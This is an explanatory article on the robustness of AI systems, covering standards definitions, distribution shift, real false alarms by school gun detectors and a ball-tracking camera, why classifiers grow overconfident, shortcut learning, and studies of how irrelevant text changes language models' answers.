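# Robustness of AI systems: unrelated inputs, unintended behaviour and steady performance

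## What robustness means for an AI system

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working about as well as usual when conditions around it change, and to avoid absurd mistakes about things that have nothing to do with its task. The term applies to image classifiers, speech recognisers, language models and robots. Most of these systems learn their behaviour from examples, and the conditions in which people use them never quite match those examples.

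Japan's government gives a short but unusually full definition of robustness. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published version 1.2 of their non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business* on 31 March 2026. Under "Safety", the ministries ask companies to keep a system's level of performance steady under various circumstances and to ensure that "grossly incorrect judgments are not made for irrelevant events".

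That is two demands, and an invented example shows the difference between them. Cameras in a school feed a program that judges each object people carry past as harmless or as a weapon, and alerts staff whenever it reports a weapon. On an ordinary day it makes 200,000 judgements on harmless objects such as bags, umbrellas, phones and clarinet cases. Real weapons almost never appear. If the program is wrong about one harmless object in a thousand, staff receive 200 false alerts a day. To bring that down to one a day, the program can make only one error in 200,000 judgements, a rate of 0.0005%.

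Suppose one version of the program makes 20 such errors every day, whether in sunshine, in rain or at dusk, and finds real weapons equally well in all three conditions. Its performance is steady, but in one of the 20 errors it reports a child's lunchbox as a handgun with 99% confidence. That is a gross error, a judgement so wrong that a competent person would not make it. The lunchbox is an unrelated input, one that carries no information about the task.

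Suppose another version never mistakes a lunchbox for a weapon, but at dusk it misses half the weapons it would have found at noon. The image is grainy, and a guard watching the same screen would miss them too. None of these errors is gross, but performance has fallen sharply. A system can therefore meet either demand while failing the other, so a developer has to test for both.

### Can any system perform "under any circumstances"?

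The international standards contain only the demand for steady performance, and several of them state it more strongly. ISO and IEC jointly publish most technical standards for AI. In an overview of robustness in neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021) defined robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC (2025) repeats the phrase in a draft on statistical testing, which takes its terms from the two bodies' common vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, reissued that vocabulary in a corrected version this July, with separate clauses on robustness, reliability and resilience.

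The AI quality standard ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by the software-architecture project arc42, defines robustness as maintaining "functional correctness", rather than "performance", under any circumstances. This avoids confusion because "performance" usually means speed to a software engineer, but how well the system does its task to an AI researcher. A second edition is on the way, and voting on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, closed in March 2026.

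ISO and IEC have also published a milder definition in another document, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), which defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, uses this definition. NIST is revising the framework.

No useful system can meet the "any circumstances" version if it is taken literally. A note to the ISO/IEC definition allows for hardware failure, and a camera with a severed cable detects nothing. Even when the hardware works, an image taken through a snow-covered lens doesn't contain the information needed to tell a weapon from an umbrella, and more training can't restore it. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* page quotes a remark from the standard that is close to a concession, that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all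 observed circumstances".

A system can maintain its level of performance without always being right, for example by being correct nine times in ten everywhere. But a definition that requires only a steady level can be met by a system that is steadily inaccurate. A coin toss in place of the school's program would be right half the time, whatever the weather, the school or the share of weapons among the objects. It would come closer to "any circumstances" than any trained model, while reporting about 100,000 harmless objects as weapons every day.

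To be usable, the definition must also set a minimum level of performance worth maintaining and a boundary on where it applies. The standards writers have been more careful about the boundary in their working documents than in their headline definition. In a standard on mathematical proof methods, ISO/IEC (2023) wrote that robustness is "inseparable from the domain where a neural network is operating". The domain is the set of possible inputs, described by attributes that someone can check. For a face-detection system, these might be that the face is at least 40 pixels high and wide and that more than 70% of it is visible.

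The 2025 ISO/IEC draft builds on this by dividing robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended domain, such as a bad microphone for a system that recognises the German of Germany. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside that domain, such as an Austrian speaker using the same system. For both kinds, the tester sets a threshold beforehand. Where the method compares two performance figures, the system passes if the drop between them is below the threshold. The draft thus replaces "any circumstances" with specified circumstances and a maximum loss of performance.

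That claim can be tested, but it leaves two gaps. First, steady performance may be the wrong goal outside the domain. In an unexpected setting, NIST asks that the system behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. For the school, that could mean telling staff that a camera is blind. Second, a drop in average performance does not show what kinds of mistakes the system made. Twenty false alerts over realistic toy pistols and twenty over lunchboxes give the same figure, even though the lunchbox alerts are gross errors. NIST advises evaluators to consider that some failures cause more harm than others, but only the Japanese definition makes absurd judgements a matter of robustness in their own right.

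### Data, distributions and shift

Engineers describe these "circumstances" with a few terms from statistics. Training data are the examples to which an algorithm fits a model. Test data are separate examples that developers use to estimate how well the finished model handles new cases. That estimate is worthless if the test data repeat the training data, just as an exam mark is worthless if pupils have already seen the answers.

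A distribution is the full account of how often each kind of input occurs together with each right answer. For a bakery it would cover who comes in, at what hour, and what they buy. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the right answer and *p*(*x*, *y*) for how probable the pair is. There are two ways to take this apart:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* given *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* given *y*)

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one the system encounters in use. Each standard type is a change in one factor.

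| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* given *x*) | A dictation app learned from adult voices, and now children use it. |
| In how common each answer is | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* given *y*) | A symptom checker learned from summer patients, and now it is flu season. |
| In the relation between input and answer | *p*(*y* given *x*) | Often *p*(*x*) | A new metro station opens, and the same flat fetches a higher price. |

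For the school, the change in the middle row does the most to make a good test result misleading, though it looks the most harmless because flu itself has not changed. Suppose the developer tests the program on 1,000 weapons and 1,000 harmless objects. It finds every weapon and is wrong about one harmless object in a thousand, so 1,000 of its 1,001 alerts are right, or 99.9%. If the program has the same error rates in the school, on a day when one real weapon appears it will raise about 201 alerts, of which one is right, or about 0.5%. The program handles each kind of object as well as before, but weapons are now a much smaller share of what it sees, so each alert is less useful to the person who receives it.

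The other shifts also occur at the school. New uniforms or a refitted corridor change the inputs. If the drama club starts rehearsing with prop swords, a shape that used to warrant an alert no longer does, so the relation between input and correct answer changes. In practice, several of these shifts occur together.

An out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of a shoe in an app for identifying plants. The ISO/IEC draft differs slightly from ordinary research usage because it sets the boundary by the intended domain, while machine-learning researchers usually set it by the training data. A photograph of the school entrance in the first snowfall can be well inside the domain and still be out of distribution, because the training data has no photographs of the entrance in snow. Developers most need to find cases like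 this, since the system has to handle them and its training did not prepare it to.

A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as blur, noise or a reworded sentence. A greasy thumbprint on a phone's lens, for example, alters the picture but not the scene. Other examples in the same draft include power-line noise in heart traces and typing errors that swap neighbouring letters. Perturbations are convenient because a tester can increase them gradually and see where the system starts to fail. Each perturbation acts on one input, but applying it to every image in the test data creates an artificial shift in the inputs. Much robustness testing works this way.

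### Accuracy, stability and robustness

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the true values on a particular set of inputs. Robustness is how well the system keeps that accuracy when the inputs change. European rules make robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI under those rules, says that robustness preserves the accuracy the developer measured, especially on new inputs within the system's domain.

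One system can be more accurate than another but less robust. Suppose one dictation app gets 98% of words right in a quiet room and 70% in a café, while another gets 90% right in both. For somebody who does 95% of their dictation in a quiet room and the rest in the café, the first app will get about 96.6% of words right overall and the second 90%. The first app is less robust because its accuracy drops 28 points in the café, while the second app's stays the same. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. Which app is better depends on how much harm a bad transcript in the café would do.

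Stability is easier to confuse with robustness, because both words suggest steadiness. ISO/IEC defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. The output doesn't have to be correct. If the school's program labelled every object harmless, no blur or change of light would alter its output, so it would be perfectly stable. It would be right about all 200,000 harmless objects every day, but it would miss every weapon. The coin toss has a steady success rate but no stability, since it can label the same bag harmless at nine o'clock and a weapon five minutes later.

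Stability tests are popular because, as the ISO/IEC draft points out, nobody has to label the data with right answers. The tester only compares the output before a change with the output after it. If the change should not matter but the output changes anyway, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. If the output stays the same, both may be right or both may be wrong. A stability test can therefore expose a fault in the school's program, but it cannot show that the program recognises weapons.

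### Accident and attack

Conditions can change by accident or because someone wants the system to fail. In ISO/IEC's example of accidental change, two medical scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient shifts a little, the light in the room changes or later processing adds noise. Deliberate changes include adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong.

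The sources differ on whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of in-domain robustness. The Japanese ministries discuss subtle perturbations under security, separately from their definition of robustness, and unintended behaviour under human control. AESIA treats cybersecurity as a separate but related field that contributes to robustness by protecting the system from attack.

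It is useful to distinguish accidents from attacks, however they are classified, because their risks are calculated differently. The harm from accidents depends on how often a failure occurs, so a fault that affects one harmless object in a million gives the school a false alert about once every five days. An attacker who discovers the same fault can trigger it every morning. To guard against accidents, a developer needs to know failure rates under realistic conditions. To guard against attackers, the developer needs to know the worst case, however rare. The rest of this discussion is mainly about accidental change, since a lunchbox can set off an alarm without anyone intending it.

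## How image classifiers make gross errors on unrelated inputs

A false alarm similar to the lunchbox one happened outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, 16, was holding a bag of Doritos while he and three friends waited for a lift home after football practice. The county's school cameras feed Omnilert's Gun Detect program, which searches the footage for objects that look like firearms. Shortly before 7.04 p.m. it flagged Allen. About twenty minutes later, police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the four teenagers, searched them and found no gun.

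The students sued Omnilert, the county, and several school officials and police officers in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint puts the program's confidence at 90%.

### Where the program's error ended

Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image first and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7.04. By 7.06, two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it; according to the complaint, they recognised a bag of crisps. At 7.17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7.23.

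By then, 17 minutes had passed since the correct judgement. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how it got lost. As The Banner reported, the principal had opened the video from a text message and paused it to enlarge the image, and someone who zooms in on a phone screen can easily overlook the cancellation. A better classifier would have prevented the alert about Allen, but the police came because of an outdated message, a problem that improving the classifier would not fix. Omnilert similarly said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" in its statement for WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

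Whether the alert was a gross error depends on who counts as the competent person. Three officials dismissed it within two minutes. Omnilert's reviewer did not, and a company spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the image "closely resembled a gun". The inspector general found that the bag alone had not triggered the alert. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip, and the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of his hand. This suggests that the program may have responded to his grip as much as to the object.

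Omnilert and the school superintendent both said that the system had worked as intended, and this has some merit. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and a developer who takes that view will set a low threshold and accept many false alerts. But a low threshold only explains why staff are alerted to doubtful cases, not why the program was 90% confident that a crisp packet was a gun.

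Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that did reach the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to such a call. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some of them concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. And because weapons are so rare in schools, even an accurate program will raise mostly false alerts, as in the invented example.

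Human review failed sooner in Oviedo, Florida, where a program from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) reports that ZeroEyes' analysts, who are supposed to confirm each alert, did not stop this one, and the middle school went into a "code red" lockdown. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the way the student held the clarinet may have played a part here too.

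A gun detector can also fail without misclassifying an image. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead while Omnilert's system was running. According to *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026), the company said the shooter had not brandished the gun within view of the cameras that ran the detector. If so, the detector had no image of the gun to misclassify. A student injured in the attack has sued, alleging that the company did not adequately disclose such limits.

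An older and less serious error occurred on 24 October 2020, when the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United and streamed the match through an automatic camera made by Pixellot. The camera was programmed to follow the light-coloured ball, according to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. John McCrossan, one of the linesmen, is bald, and sunlight was reflecting off his head. The camera kept turning to him, and viewers missed some of the play, as STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* reported. The club employed no camera operator who could have turned it back to the ball. According to a viewer's post in PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee's Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020), the commentator could only apologise.

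The resemblance was not close. The error was gross by any definition, and it reached the audience directly.

News reports can show what a program got wrong, but rarely why. Researchers have found three reasons a classifier may make such errors. It may have no way to answer "none of these". Its confidence may increase on inputs unlike any in its training data. Or it may rely on a cue that merely appeared alongside the right answer during training.

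### A choice with no "none of these"

An image classifier of the usual kind ends by computing one number, a score, for each class it knows. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into percentages, the classifier applies a formula called softmax. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, then

confidence in class *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₖ))

where e is about 2.718. Every confidence comes out above zero, and together they add up to exactly 100%. So the classifier always distributes all of its confidence among the classes on its list, whatever the picture shows.

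Suppose a version of the school's program has three classes: weapon, phone and umbrella. It receives a picture of a handgun and then a picture of a lunchbox, which is none of the three.

| Picture | Score for weapon | Score for phone | Score for umbrella | Confidence in weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun | 6 | 1 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Lunchbox | −4 | −9 | −10 | 99.1% |

For the handgun, e⁶ is about 403.4, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is exactly 1, and 403.4 divided by their sum is 0.991. The lunchbox scores are the same three numbers with 10 subtracted from each. Subtracting 10 from a score divides its exponential by e¹⁰, which cancels because it divides every term in the numerator and denominator, so the result depends only on the differences between scores. The lunchbox therefore also gets 99.1% for handgun, even though it scored far lower than the handgun on every class, because its scores for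 phone and umbrella were lower still.

In standard training, the developer rewards the network for the softmax confidence it assigns to the right class, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change that confidence. Training therefore doesn't give the general level of the scores a fixed meaning, so the −4 doesn't show that the program had identified the lunchbox as not a weapon. In practice, the general level often carries some information, and several methods for detecting unsuitable inputs use it.

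How much of the Kenwood alert could softmax explain? Less than one might think. A gun detector can have a correct answer for a crisp packet, namely "no gun". With two classes, softmax reduces to a function of a single gap *d*, the weapon score minus the harmless score:

confidence in weapon = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of zero between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. If Omnilert's figure came from a formula of this kind, something in the image had raised the weapon score to 2.2 points above the other score before softmax converted the gap into a percentage.

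Because weapons are rare, most of the school's alerts are false, and the percentage shown with them is misleading. Suppose half of the images in the program's training data showed weapons, and that on such a mixture the program is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90%. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of a weapon. On a day when one real weapon appears in the school, if nothing else has changed, the odds become 9 to 200,000, so an alert at 90% has about one chance in 22,000 of concerning a real weapon. A guard who reads "90%" as nine chances in ten is very wrong, and he can't tell this from the screen.

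### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks become more confident as inputs grow less like the training data.

The family is named after a simple operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each unit in a layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU then passes the sum on if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The proof depends on how little this operation bends the network's output.

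1. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network as a whole does nothing more complicated than take weighted sums of its inputs and add constants. For an input *x*, the scores are *Vx* + *a*, where *V* is a table of weights with one row per class and *a* is a list of constants.

2. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of all possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own *V* and *a*.

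3. Take some input *x* and multiply every number in it by a factor α. As α grows, the input travels outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that has left one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

4. In that last region, the score for class *k* is α times a fixed number plus a constant. The gap between the leading class and every other class therefore grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on gaps, so the confidence in the leading class approaches 100%.

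Suppose that, in the last region, the weapon score exceeds the harmless score by α − 1. At α = 3 the gap is 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at α = 6 and 99.995% at α = 11. The network was trained on no data near these inputs, yet its confidence keeps rising as they move further from the training data.

The theorem applies only to networks whose output is piecewise linear in this way, which includes those built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU, and the usual pooling operations. In each region, no two rows of *V* may be identical, because the gap between two classes with the same row would stay the same however large the input grew. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition. The result holds for "almost any" input, which excludes a vanishingly small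 set of directions in which two classes tie. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

That last condition fails for photographs. Pixel values in a digital image are limited to a fixed range, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white, so multiplying them by 11 does not produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. It can still become high enough to cause trouble. When Hein's team trained networks to report low confidence on images of random noise, small adjustments to the noise produced high confidence again.

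Another reason not to attribute the crisp packet error to the theorem is that "far away" in the proof refers to the size of the input. A photograph of a lunchbox is no larger in this sense than a photograph of a handgun, because both are grids of numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem does show that unfamiliarity alone doesn't necessarily lower confidence. It applies most directly to systems that take unbounded measurements, such as temperature readings. If a temperature sensor breaks and reports 9,999 degrees, a ReLU network may well classify the reading with complete confidence.

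Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, only delays the effect, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since confidence on these inputs is high. The fault isn't inherent in softmax, however. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are too, and softmax spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes. They describe obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

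Researchers observed these errors before they had the theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) started from random images, altered them step by step, and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence in some class. The resulting patterns meant nothing to a human viewer, and some resembled television static, but well-regarded networks of the time labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. These "fooling images" provide little evidence of how often such errors happen by accident, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

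### Shortcuts

The error with the bald linesman can be explained without either of these. In footage of a football match filmed from the stand, the ball is usually the only small, bright, round object against the grass, so a system that follows such objects will do well on almost every minute of it. Brightness is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. Pixellot's camera may or may not have learned its preference for pale objects from data, but it failed as a system with this shortcut would, by following the linesman's head when the sun made it bright.

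The best-known study of a shortcut is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Zech and colleagues collected about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new images from the same hospitals and from the others.

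They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

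Much of the missing performance had come from recognizing the hospital rather than examining the lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, while at NIH only 1.2% did. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 without any examination of the lungs. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images. Small details reveal the hospital, such as the metal token that a technician places in the corner of the picture to mark left and right.

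A lower score in a new hospital could have other causes, such as different equipment or patients, so the researchers also trained a network on images selected so that pneumonia was equally common at NIH and Mount Sinai. It performed about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common at one of the two, performance improved on images from NIH and Mount Sinai but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, because the researchers had changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

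The token in the corner is an unrelated input inside an otherwise relevant picture. The ordinary test could not reveal that the network was using it, because the test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images. The shortcut therefore worked equally well on both sets and raised the test score.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem extends beyond reliance on a single misleading cue. They trained many image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test, but some did much better than others on altered versions of the same images, such as pixelated ones. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently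 in use.

In the school example, a developer might train two copies of the program, find that each is wrong about one harmless object in a thousand, and install whichever finished training first. One copy relies more on the shape of a barrel, and the other on an arm held stiffly at the hip. Testing doesn't reveal this difference because the two features appear together in the test data. It becomes apparent when a pupil brings in a clarinet, which the first copy is more likely to mistake for a gun.

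In the Kenwood case, Allen's grandfather suspects that the program flagged his grandson because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias because, according to The Banner's summary, the software considers only moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That describes the software's purpose, but doesn't settle whether its error rate differs between groups. Similarly, Zech's networks weren't meant to identify hospitals, but that didn't settle whether they made use of the hospital. Testing the grandfather's suspicion would require comparing the number of false alerts per person filmed in each group.

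### Do vision-language models still have these faults?

Large vision-language models, which take in pictures and reply in text, have replaced specialised classifiers for many purposes. They differ from those classifiers in ways that affect each of the three causes.

Vision-language models also use softmax, but they use it to pick the next piece of text from a vocabulary of many thousands. They can answer "neither" or "I can't tell", so softmax doesn't force them to put a lunchbox into one of three classes. Whether a model gives such an answer depends on its training and on the question. For example, a user who asks "Is this a gun or a phone?" reintroduces the forced choice.

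The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to these models. Most of them rescale the numbers inside each layer to a standard size, so larger inputs no longer produce ever larger scores, and many use smoother operations in place of the ReLU. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that they must be overconfident far from their training data, though they could still be.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that leading vision language models often rely on shortcuts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked models to count. On average the models were right about 17% of the time, and they tended to give the number that was correct for the familiar version. Accuracy rose markedly when the researchers removed the background, which fits the idea that the surroundings had prompted the familiar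 answer.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave leading models, including GPT-5, medical questions that originally came with images, but with the images removed. The models often still chose the right answer, which they could only have done from the wording, the answer options or memorised material. A good score on the original questions is therefore weak evidence that a model examined the image.

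Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, and the newest ones may not miscount the stripes as often. The tests remain more useful than the scores because it is easy to alter the one detail that matters, or remove the picture altogether, and repeat the tests on any new model.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the school's program has reported a lunchbox as a weapon with 99% confidence. Different faults need different remedies, so it's worth having an engineer spend an afternoon finding out which one caused the error.

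The quickest check is to read the list of classes. If the only classes are weapon, phone and umbrella, the program could not have classified the lunchbox correctly, and the engineer can fix that before looking for a subtler cause. The engineer can add a class for other objects, retrain with a wide variety of them, and test whether the error also goes away for objects that were not in the new training data. If the list already included "harmless", a correct answer was available, so a forced choice does not explain the error.

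An engineer can test whether a network was extrapolating when it failed on an input. The engineer compares the input's values with the range of values in the training data, then multiplies the input by a series of factors above and below one. The network was extrapolating if the input lies well outside the training range, the gap between the class scores grows linearly with the factor, and the confidence falls once the input is back within the range. Ordinary photographs will usually test negative because a camera's pixel values have a fixed maximum. The test is more often useful for other sensors, or after someone has changed the software that prepares the images and forgotten to rescale them.

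To find a shortcut, the engineer has to change one thing at a time. In the Kenwood case, if the position of the hand triggered the alert, as the inspector general's account implies, an actor who holds a phone or a wallet at the same angle near the hip should also trigger it, and one who holds the crisp packet out at arm's length should not. If the shine of the foil triggered it, as Omnilert's spokesperson suggested, the results should be reversed. In Inverness, putting a cap on the linesman would have been an adequate test. One pair of pictures proves little, because any change may slightly affect a program's output, so the engineer should repeat the swap over a few hundred scenes and compare the alert rates with and without the suspected cue.

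Training several more copies from different random starts helps the developer decide what to do next. If all the copies make the same mistake about the lunchbox, the cue is probably built into the data, and the developer must change the data. If the copies score the same on the test but disagree about the lunchbox, the data doesn't determine how a model classifies it, and the developer can at least choose among the copies using a test on which they differ.

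The faults also combine. An arm at the wrong angle may raise the weapon score by a few points, and softmax will then turn a five-point gap between scores into a probability of 99%. Training against the shortcut would correct the error on that lunchbox, but the program would still have no way to flag an object unlike anything in its training data.

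## How irrelevant text changes a language model's answer

When somebody asks a language model a question, the software around the model often adds search results, earlier messages, log files and web pages before the model answers. Researchers call the parts that don't help to answer the question distractors. Distractors might cause a model to add 11 and 9 incorrectly, even though a person would get 20 whatever else was on the page. Several groups have measured how much distractors affect models' answers.

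### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that added a single sentence to arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Claire is 18 now and Jessica is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which does not affect the answer.

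"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" (Shi et al., 2023) tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, on arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. The researchers started with 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and produced about 58,000 variants by changing the topic of the added sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers. Of the problems that the models solved in the original form, they still solved no more than 18% with every type of added sentence.

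The 18% figure shows that the models were inconsistent, which is a fault in itself, but they may still have answered most variants correctly, because one wrong answer is enough to fail a problem. If a problem had 40 variants and a model had a 96% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all 40 right only about 20% of the time.

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped, as did taking the majority answer from several solutions. With 20 solutions per problem, at least one was right for up to 99.7% of problems, although a user who doesn't already have the answer can't tell which one.

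Newer models largely pass this test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of problem to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a harder version using arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors. They found that models were still sensitive to the distractors, though training on strong distractors helped.

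### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested distractors that, unlike the sentence about Claire's father, have no meaning. The researchers generated strings of three to eight random letters, such as "cfkywa" and "jqesq", removed any that were too common in English, and joined the rest into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens, or about 21,000 characters, each. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The researchers put a block before a question and compared the model's answers with its answers to the question alone.

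The set-up is unrealistic, because hardly anyone will send a model 10,000 tokens of gibberish, but it isolates the effect of irrelevant text. The pseudo-words contain no evidence about the question and no tempting wrong answer, so if they change the model's answer, irrelevant text can do so even when it contains nothing misleading.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Google on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA Verified has short factual ones. The researchers turned reasoning off where possible and otherwise set it to the minimum. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times after a block of pseudo-words,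 with each of the ten blocks used twice.

Average accuracy hardly changed in most cases. There were some larger changes. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at averages would conclude that gibberish had no effect on it.

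The averages hide changes on individual questions, and Zhang and colleagues defined two measures to find them. For each question, take the share of right answers after pseudo-words and subtract the share of right answers to the bare question. Call this change Δ. With *n* questions,

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / *n*

so gains and losses both count as positive. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the tenth of the questions where Δ is lowest.

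In a hypothetical ten-question test, irrelevant text changes the share of right answers by +0.5 on one question, +0.3 on another, nothing on six, −0.2 on one and −0.6 on the last. These changes add up to zero, so average accuracy stays the same. The absolute changes add up to 1.6, which gives an average of 0.16 per question, the instability. The worst tenth is a single question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.6. The model might have gone from answering that question correctly nine times in ten to three times in ten.

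This could happen at the school if it used a language model to screen its 200 false alerts a day. Suppose the model reads a description of each image and dismisses 190 of them. Then somebody adds the week's lunch menu to the prompt. The model now passes on ten alerts that it used to dismiss, and dismisses the ten that it used to pass on. It is still right about 190 of the 200, so its accuracy doesn't change, but guards now stop different pupils because of the menu.

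The results for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 are near the two ends of the range. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on bare questions | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
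| GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

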